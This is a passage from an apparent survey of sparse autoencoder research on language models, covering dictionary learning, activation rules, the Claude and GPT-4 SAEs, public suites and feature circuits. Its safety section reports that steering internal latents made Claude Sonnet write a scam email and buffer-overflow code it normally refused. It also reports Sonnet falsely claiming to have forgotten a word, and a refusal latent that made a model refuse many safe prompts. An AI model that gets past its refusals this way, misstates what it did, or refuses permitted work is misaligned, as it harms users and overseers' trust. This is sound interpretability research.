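No single neuron matched the Arabic latent. The latent's direction included 27 neurons with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest weights were negative. The neuron whose activations matched it best responded to a mixture of languages that included only a little Arabic. In his replication on another one-layer model, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda found that a single neuron largely explained only 4 percent of latents, and that 92 percent were spread across more than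 ten neurons.

Removing the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. Together these results are strong evidence that the latent is part of the model's computation. The evidence is weaker for the thousands of latents that nobody examined in this way.

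### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries split a smaller dictionary's latents into more specific ones, an effect Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three latents was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The two predicted similar tokens, but the digit latent gave much lower scores to further digits, which makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. They had not expected a one-layer model to make this distinction, and a probe would have found it only if someone had thought to label it.

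Other splits were harder to explain, because one might have expected the model to represent a word and the subject of the text separately and add them together. One large dictionary had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The one for "the" in text about machine learning promoted words like "dataset" and "classifier", while a more general one promoted mathematical terms such as "denominator".

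The SAE's penalty could explain why a single latent represents a combination such as "the" in physics, since it favours one latent for two features that occur together. Bricken and colleagues thought that the model itself was also partly responsible, because a direction dedicated to "the" in physics gives a more precise prediction than adding "words that follow 'the'" to "words used in physics". Their experiments could not separate the two explanations.

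Splitting also changes how to interpret a dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary summarizes the model and a large one fills in the details, so finding the exact number of features may matter less than it seems. But they also considered that some features might be continuous families with no finite number of members, in which case splitting could go on indefinitely. Features in a small dictionary could both split and merge in a larger one, so the latents did not form a neat tree.

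### The same latents in a second model

To test whether latents were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data with a different random seed, then trained a separate SAE on it. They matched each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when neurons were matched the same way. The Arabic latent and its match had a correlation of 0.91.

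The effects on output scores agreed less well. The correlation was only 0.23 for the two Arabic latents, although both promoted Arabic characters. A more extreme pair responded to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and predicted the full stop that follows it. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token that both strongly promoted. The researchers attributed most of the remaining weights to interference, which can differ between models because it serves no purpose.

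The comparison shows that the latents, unlike the neurons, are repeatable across the two transformers. It is weaker evidence that the latents are properties of the model rather than of the text, because both transformers were trained on the same text and an SAE can pick up patterns in it.

### Residual stream or MLP

A researcher on the Pythia project compared the two studies in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The most important difference was where in the model the SAEs' input vectors came from.

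| | Pythia study | Anthropic study |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | Outputs of the MLP neurons |
| Layers in the language model | 6 or 24 | 1 |
| Parameters, not counting the token tables | 19 million or 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Entries per vector | 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Vectors used to train an SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size relative to the vector | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |
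| Dead latents | Left as they were | Reset during training |

MLP activations show what one block has just computed. They are the activations of individual neurons, which many researchers had hoped would be interpretable, so the Anthropic study could test directly whether latents were easier to interpret than neurons. The residual stream contains everything that earlier blocks have written, and a latent found there does not show which block wrote it. But the Pythia study could follow information from layer to layer, which is impossible in a one-layer model.

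In the Anthropic model, latents could affect one another only through the text. For example, one latent was active on words in capitals and promoted an underscore, while another was active on underscores and promoted words in capitals. Together they could produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one token at a time.

The Pythia team also tried MLP activations. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but in some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. The Anthropic team had more success, perhaps partly because they used resampling and trained for much longer, but their model was also far simpler. The agreement between the studies is encouraging, but neither repeated the other's experiment, and their main results came from different kinds of vector. Nanda's replication was closer to the Anthropic study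 because he also trained his SAE on the MLP of a one-layer model. Many of the SAE's latents were interpretable.

### How much the evidence could support

In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues reported a serious flaw in the automated scores. Latents from their shuffled-we1ght copy of the transformer received a higher median score than those from the trained model, apparently because more of them responded to only one token, which makes a latent very easy to describe. Among latents that responded to more than one token, the trained model's scored higher, as they did in Jermyn's ratings. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar scores for random and trained transformers of several sizes. The same bias may have raised the Pythia SAEs' scores in the early layers, where a token's vector is still close to the token itself.

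Bricken and colleagues also thought their figure of 79 percent for recovered loss was an overestimate. They reported that a new transformer with a small MLP could recover a similar share. The figure also measures how well the SAE's output replaces the original activations, not how well anyone understands them.

A stricter test would replace each activation with the value a language model predicts from the latent's written description. If the transformer still worked, the descriptions would have captured what matters. The researchers estimated that the test would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 latents, and did not attempt it.

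Summarizing their work, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". For example, an SAE with 100 latents for each neuron in an MLP of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it could cost more than training the language model. Anthropic had promising early results on larger models, and within a year several groups had trained SAEs on models of practical size.

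The evidence did not fully support the claim that the science was mostly done. No experiment had shown that the latents were the units the model computes with, or that describing them would together explain its behaviour. Looking back on the 2022 report, Sharkey still expected SAEs to be central to the field, but he thought they probably split features too finely and find directions that are easy to separate instead of those that matter most to the network. SAEs also provided no automatic way to summarise how features interact, which an explanation of a circuit would need.

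## Scaling sparse autoencoders to large models

The SAEs of 2023 had several problems that grew more serious with size. The L1 penalty made activations too small. Its weight λ controlled L0 only indirectly, so researchers had to train several SAEs to get one with the sparsity they wanted. Larger dictionaries also split features into finer pieces and had more dead latents. In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed a fix for each problem. Most of the fixes change only the function that turns the encoder's output into activations.

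### Separating presence from strength

In a ReLU SAE, a single number p_i, latent i's dot product plus bias, determines both whether the latent is active and how strongly. Suppose p_i is 2 when the feature is present and, because other features overlap with it, 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the latent is active even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 1.7.

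Gated SAEs, which a group at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, compute two numbers for each latent:

z_i = ReLU(m_i) if g_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate g_i determines whether the latent is active, and m_i determines its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer shrinks the strengths.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got a similar effect from one number and a threshold θ_i that the SAE learns for each latent:

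z_i = p_i if p_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, the values 2 and 0.3 become 2 and 0. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to θ_i at the threshold. The researchers also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. In the earlier example with λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty lowered the best activation for a lone feature of strength 2 to 1.8. With the new penalty, the loss for any positive activation a is (2 − a)² + 0.4, which is smallest at a = 2. A lone feature weaker than about 0.63 is still lost, because activating its latent would lower the squared error by less than the 0.4 penalty.

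The number of active latents still provides no gradient on a single token, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly with θ_i because a few values of p_i always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and his co-authors estimated the slope of this average from the values of p_i in a narrow window around θ_i. Training then raises the threshold if the weakest activations above it each reduce the squared error by less than λ, and lowers it if they reduce the error by more.

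### Choosing the number of active latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their group at OpenAI used TopK, a rule from earlier work on images:

z_i = p_i if p_i is among the k largest values for that token, and 0 otherwise

The loss is then the squared error, and researchers set L0 by choosing k. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, which means the original strengths had been too low. The corrections were smaller in TopK SAEs and showed no bias in either direction.

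TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably a mistake and that it would be better to fix only the average. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed later in 2024, fixes the average by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with the values 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 2 for the second. Because a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, researchers switch to a fixed threshold once training ends.

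The published comparisons don't settle which rule is best, because each group found its own design best or tied for best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did best overall, with gated SAEs close behind. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK. In the Gemma study, the latents of all three were about equally easy to interpret in both human and language-model evaluations, so the choice among them probably matters less than removing the L1 penalty. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than gated SAEs that were active on over a tenth of all tokens. These latents were harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000.

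### When one latent swallows another

None of these rules prevents splitting, and a low L0 encourages a related fault called absorption. Suppose a model represents "city" and "London" along orthogonal directions u and v, and "London" never occurs without "city". With one latent for each feature, reconstructing u + v takes two active latents. If the second latent points along u + v instead, it can reconstruct London on its own. The "city" latent then does not activate on London but still activates on Paris. Training favors this change because the reconstruction is perfect and the code is sparser, but anyone who relies on the "city" latent to detect cities will miss London.

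Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues described in 2025, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m of them must reconstruct the vector without the rest, for several values of m:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m = c + Σ_(i ≤ m) z_i d_i

The loss changes, but the latents usually still follow the BatchTopK rule. Suppose the "city" latent is in the smallest group and the "London" latent comes later. On London, the smallest group's squared error is 2 if "city" is inactive and 1 if it is active. This difference pushes training to keep general latents active while later ones add detail. Because the early latents have to work in several reconstructions at once, the full dictionary is usually somewhat less accurate.

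### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues presented the first SAEs for a large commercial model. Most of these repairs were not yet in common use. The team studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, in the version customers were using. Their SAEs still used ReLU and an L1 penalty, but they multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction instead of fixing that length at one. They believed shrinkage still did significant harm.

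The compute needed to train an SAE depends mainly on the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller SAEs to find the best balance between the two. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to plan the largest run.

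| Latents | Dead | Left alive, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live latents.

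Even 12 million latents did not cover every concept Sonnet could use. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latents. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of around a billion living latents. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

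### The Golden Gate Bridge

One latent in the largest dictionary activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE had trained only on text.

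To steer the model, the researchers fixed, or "clamped", a latent at a chosen value v at every token:

x′ = x + (v − z_i) d_i

Clamping a latent leaves the reconstruction error in place, as ablation by subtraction does. When Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a model steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day.

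Most of the interesting effects required setting a latent to values outside its observed range. The researchers attributed this to changing one latent while leaving related ones alone. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model tended to repeat one token endlessly.

A latent for errors in code is stronger evidence that SAEs can find abstract features. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Clamping the latent high made the model predict an error message for a correct program, and clamping it to a negative value made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault. Another latent responded to functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. Clamping it made the model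 predict that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

How strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed each active latent in turn. The five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. In this example and one other, the effect of removal had a correlation of 0.12 with activation and 0.81 with a gradient estimate similar to those behind saliency maps. The researchers admitted that the Bryant example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method mostly found latents for the wording of the input or the output.

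### Latents related to safety

The researchers also looked for latents connected to harm, and found ones for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, bias, flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons and AI systems that improve themselves. Many of these latents affected Sonnet's behaviour. Clamping the scam latent made the model write a fraudulent email that it normally refused to produce. Clamping the latent for security flaws made it write a C program that copied text into a block of memory too small to hold it.

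In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot delete part of its prompt. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

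Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these latents. Ordinary training text contains many stories about betrayal and killer robots, and a model needs some representation of lying to process them. The researchers distinguished "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". Questions to Sonnet about itself activated latents for dangerous AI, among others, but such a latent might be active simply because the model was explaining that its training made it harmless. They said they had not shown that any of the latents were useful for safety. That would require knowing when a latent is active in normal use, and their training data contained no conversations with the assistant.

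They also compared steering with latents to steering with vectors that don't require an SAE. For seven cases in which a latent had worked, they computed a vector as the difference between the average activations on one or two examples with the concept and a similar number without it. These vectors steered about as well in two cases and failed in five. They tuned the steering strengths by hand and noted that more examples might have reversed the result.

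### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published an SAE for GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7 percent of its 16 million latents were dead, so it had more live latents than the largest Sonnet dictionary, which had twice as many in total.

They credited this to two changes. First, they initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction. Second, they added a loss term to revive dead latents during training. This term trained the dead latents with the largest values of p_i, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the living latents. Without these changes, up to 90 percent of the latents died in tests on GPT-2.

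Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes to see how the error depends on the number of latents n and the number k active on each token. For GPT-4 they fitted

error(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where the error is the share of variance that remains unexplained. With k = 32, the formula gives about 42 percent for 131,072 latents and 36 percent for eight times as many. The second term does not depend on n, so at this k the error cannot fall below about 20 percent however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggested that part of each vector may be noise or have some other structure, which would limit how far the strong form of the assumption about directions can hold. The floor is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, though, and the 16-million-latent SAE had not trained long enough to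 test it. At the same k, larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4's own vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but this measure makes any SAE on the residual stream look better than it is. They therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions. It came to 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4, which gives a much better idea of how incomplete the SAE is.

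Gao and colleagues also pointed out that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the real goal. An infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible vector would be perfectly accurate and maximally sparse but explain nothing. They tried other measures of quality, mostly on SAEs for GPT-2, including whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification tasks and whether removing a latent affected only a few output scores. SAEs with more latents generally did better on both. In the GPT-4 SAE, however, many latents still had no single clear meaning when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones.

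### Why the residual stream became the usual site

Both groups trained on the residual stream, although Anthropic's 2023 study had used the outputs of MLP neurons. Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. First, the residual stream's vector has fewer entries than an MLP's hidden layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train. Second, the residual stream halfway through the model seemed likely to contain abstract features. Third, a model can build up a feature over several layers. If the MLPs in layers 17 and 18 each compute part of a feature, an SAE trained on either MLP alone can find only that part, but the residual stream after layer 18 contains the sum of both.

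A single SAE on the residual stream can describe what all the earlier layers have written there. Steering is also simple, because every later layer takes the stream as its input, so adding a direction once affects them all. The latents do not merely copy neurons that researchers could have read directly, since for 82 percent of the latents sampled from Sonnet's smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

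The drawback, as with the Pythia SAEs, is that a latent does not show which component produced the feature it represents. In the question about Poland's capital, an SAE placed after layer 19 might have a latent for "Warsaw", but its activation would not show that the layer's MLP had just added the city. To find the source, researchers need interventions on individual components or a tool such as a transcoder. Features that the model finishes computing in later layers are also still incomplete at this point.

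SAEs at different layers also learn much of the same material, since most of the stream carries over from one layer to the next. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) removed this overlap by using a linear formula to predict each chosen layer's vector from the previous chosen layer's, then training the SAE only on the remainder. In Pythia-1.4B, this explained 78 to 86 percent of the total variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. Yet when the researchers replaced four layers at once with reconstructions made from the model's original vectors, the model's predictions suffered less than with ordinary SAEs. When each SAE instead received vectors already changed by earlier replacements, ReSAE did better only with 160 or more active latents per token.

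### Public suites

Anthropic and OpenAI did not release the weights of their commercial models, so outside researchers could not run the main experiments on those models. Several organisations have since trained SAEs for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main SAE suites with its own, Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

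| Suite | Language models | Sites | Main dictionary sizes | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
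| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The two Gemma suites and Llama Scope also include transcoders. All these dictionaries are far smaller than those for Sonnet and GPT-4, but most of the suites cover every layer, whereas the Sonnet and GPT-4 studies each concentrated on one.

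He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, used instruction-tuned models, while Qwen-Scope mainly uses base models. Their suite covers every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational web pages, so others can repeat the work, but these pages contain little of the dialogue the models are meant for. They promised to release the weights in the months after publication. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing the residual stream or MLP outputs with their reconstructions did less damage than replacing attention outputs with theirs.

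As a demonstration, He and colleagues looked for a latent that makes the model refuse requests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding its direction raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set from 68.5 to 95 percent, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2 to 51.6 percent. The latent evidently promotes refusal itself and does little to help the model recognise harm. Adding a random latent's direction cut refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2.3 percent, but they counted refusals only by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would have counted as compliance.

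## How sparse autoencoders became a common tool

Researchers could use the public suites instead of training their own SAEs. Pretrained SAEs first became available in early 2024 for GPT-2 small, a model far smaller than Gemma or Qwen.

### Ready-trained SAEs for GPT-2 small

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs, one for each layer of the model. Bloom, who had worked in computational biology, compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which cures nothing by itself but has led to treatments that nobody would have found otherwise. He chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively.

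Each dictionary had about 25,000 latents, or 32 for every entry in the vector. An average of 12 to 71 latents were active per token, depending on the layer, and the reconstructions explained 91 to 99 percent of the variance. Replacing one layer's vectors with reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 nats to at most 3.57.

A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours and perhaps $10 to train an SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. The new ones took about three hours each on 300 million tokens. He credited much of the reduction to advice that Anthropic had published, especially on "ghost gradients", an extra loss term for reviving dead latents. His displays of each latent's top examples and promoted tokens also followed Anthropic's design, which Callum McDougall had reproduced as free software.

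Within a day of the post, a reader found a mistake in Bloom's code for ghost gradients. Bloom ran further tests and reported that the method had not worked as intended. Many of the dead latents had disappeared because he had made the dictionaries smaller. The SAEs were still good enough to use, and people kept using them.

### A browser and a library

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, ran a website called Neuronpedia. He wrote to Bloom that he had already uploaded the first 3,000 or so latents from each layer and hoped Bloom didn't mind.

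According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Lin built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He then turned it into a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, at Bloom's urging, he dropped the game and rebuilt the site around SAEs. Visitors could now look up a latent, read the passages that activated it most, and type in new text to see whether it activated as expected.

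The launch post for the new Neuronpedia listed more than 600,000 latents with their own pages. By March 2025, Lin reported over 60 million latents and other learned concepts in 11 models, with more than 50 million written explanations. A language model presumably wrote most of these explanations, so their number measures the size of the database and is only weak evidence of how much anyone understands.

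In 2024, Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin also published SAELens, a code library for training and analysing SAEs. With a few lines of code, users can download a trained SAE and apply it to a model's activations. SourcePulse's *SAELens* lists 1,220 stars for the library on the code-sharing site GitHub, but use by large organisations is better evidence of adoption, since a star is only a bookmark. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page has instructions to load the SAEs with SAELens, and uses the name of Bloom's GPT-2 release as its example. Google DeepMind (2024) directed readers to a demonstration on Neuronpedia when it released the first Gemma Scope. It did so again in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, although by then it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

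These links show that researchers and companies relied on the same few tools. The claim that the tools caused SAEs to spread is an inference, because the tools and the later papers both followed the results of 2023, and excitement about those results could explain both. But the tools very likely made some difference, since a student with little money could study Bloom's SAEs in an afternoon.

### Mentors, forums and publicity

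Bloom made the GPT-2 SAEs while at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. His mentors were Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's 2023 study, and Arthur Conmy. Another team in the same cohort trained SAEs on the same model's attention outputs and described the work in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. Neuronpedia's launch post recommended MATS and a course called ARENA to readers who wanted to learn to work on SAEs. Charitable funders paid for much of this, including a year of Lin's work on Neuronpedia.

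A small group of people produced the dictionaries, the software, some of the training for newcomers and one of the main benchmarks. That benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), is a set of standard tests for SAEs, and its co-authors included Lin, Bloom, Tigges, Chanin, Conmy and Nanda. This overlap probably helped methods spread quickly, and perhaps the group's shared assumptions too.

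Much of the work appeared on web forums and laboratory websites instead of in journals, which let researchers respond to each other quickly. In the ghost-gradient episode, Bloom adopted Anthropic's advice within about a week, and a reader corrected him overnight. But no reviewer had checked the claim before it was posted, and anyone who read the post only on its first day would have come away with the wrong explanation.

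SAEs drew outside attention mostly when they were applied to large models. Two weeks after Golden Gate Claude, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 on his widely read blog. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), he called the interactive viewer the most fun part and noted that two of the paper's well-known authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left OpenAI. The start-up Goodfire used SAEs for two Llama models in its commercial product Ember and then released them, according to its announcement, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. These examples don't show how many people took up SAE research because of the publicity.

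Publication counts show the growth only roughly. Of the 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 to 2026 and dated each study by its final version, so a preprint from 2024 may count as 2025.

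Of the 138 studies, 61 are mainly about designing dictionaries or methods for working with latents, which shows that SAEs had become a research subject as well as a tool. Only 17 are mainly about safety or alignment, the concern that had brought many of the early researchers to the subject. The number of studies on speech or on text combined with other media rose from one in 2025 to 11 in 2026.

### Two communities

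Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* that two groups of researchers were studying the insides of language models, often without reading each other's work. The first group came from natural language processing (NLP), and it trained the probes and mapped the attention heads of the BERTology years. Its members started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

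The second group formed around Olah's work on circuits in image classifiers and moved to language in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know how much work the group was doing.

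"Mechanistic interpretability" was the second group's name for its work, but people now use it in at least four ways:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model
- any research on a model's internals
- research by members of the second community
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

A list of labelled latents fits the second meaning but not the first, since it describes what the model represents without testing cause and effect. Removing a latent and measuring the effect fits both. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would not qualify, because they are only one step in that path.

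The argument over the word was also about credit. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed the literature on probes, complained that a new paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Others joked that the newcomers were reinventing probing. Activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, is one of the clearer examples of overlooked work. In a popular guide, Nanda traced it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Sparse coding has a similar history, and *Mechanistic?* cites seven NLP papers on it from 2018 to 2023.

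Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers. Wiegreffe took a side in the earlier dispute about attention, and they assigned papers to the two communities partly by their authors' professional networks. But the publication dates, which anyone can check, support their account of who came first. They also credit the newcomers with the field's popularity, and say that NLP researchers increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic" because students and funders wanted it.

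### How surveys tell the story

Surveys usually give the history of SAEs in a few lines. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention the sparse sentence vectors of 2018 as a precedent, then the two studies of 2023, then larger dictionaries and public releases. The order is right, but the summary omits the dictionary that Yun and colleagues learned for BERT in 2021 and Conjecture's interim report of 2022. It also dates the Pythia study to 2024, the year of its conference publication, so the study appears to come after Anthropic's, although it first came out a few weeks before.

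*Mechanistic?* attributes the rush of work on SAEs to Anthropic's results and lists eleven follow-ups from the next year. This is a fair account of Anthropic's influence, as the help Bloom got from its advice shows, but the Conjecture team had the idea earlier and tried SAEs on a language model ten months before Anthropic published. Histories based on papers also tend to neglect software and mentoring, which are cited less often.

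### Circuits made of latents

Belinkov co-authored one of the first substantial applications of SAEs, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The team trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M to find the latents behind a particular behaviour and the connections between them.

One behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure was

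m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The effect of a latent is the change in m when researchers run the model on the first input but give the latent the activation a′ it has on the second. Testing every latent this way would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Suppose a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.2. The estimate is −0.2 × (0 − 3) = 0.6, so setting the latent to 0 would push the model towards "are". Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all latents at once. Marks and colleagues mostly used a slower and more accurate version based on integrated gradients.

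Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison makes the SAEs look better than they are, because some of the nodes were reconstruction errors, each of which contains everything that an SAE missed at one position. When the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance fell sharply. The circuit they examined by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21 percent of performance.

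They then used a circuit to repair a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it had learned to rely on gender. Its circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read the top examples for each, judged that 55 were unrelated to profession, and removed those. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

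| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession accuracy for the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Probe on a set of known concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 latents removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
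| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

(An accuracy of 50 percent on gender means that the output contains no information about it.)

The SAE helped by providing units that a person could judge. Marks and colleagues tried the same method with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used labels from the balanced data to pick the neurons, the result was much worse than with the SAE. A probe that could use only the similarity between the model's vectors and a set of concept vectors came closer to the SAE's result. With balanced training data, the SAE would be unnecessary, since ordinary training did as well or better.

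The method is therefore most useful when nobody has labels that separate the shortcut from the real task. Marks and colleagues argue that it works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance, but they chose gender as the shortcut when they built this test, so the test is weak evidence for that claim. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reused the method on the same biographies and model to compare an ordinary SAE with one fine-tuned for a specialised subject.

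### A toxic persona

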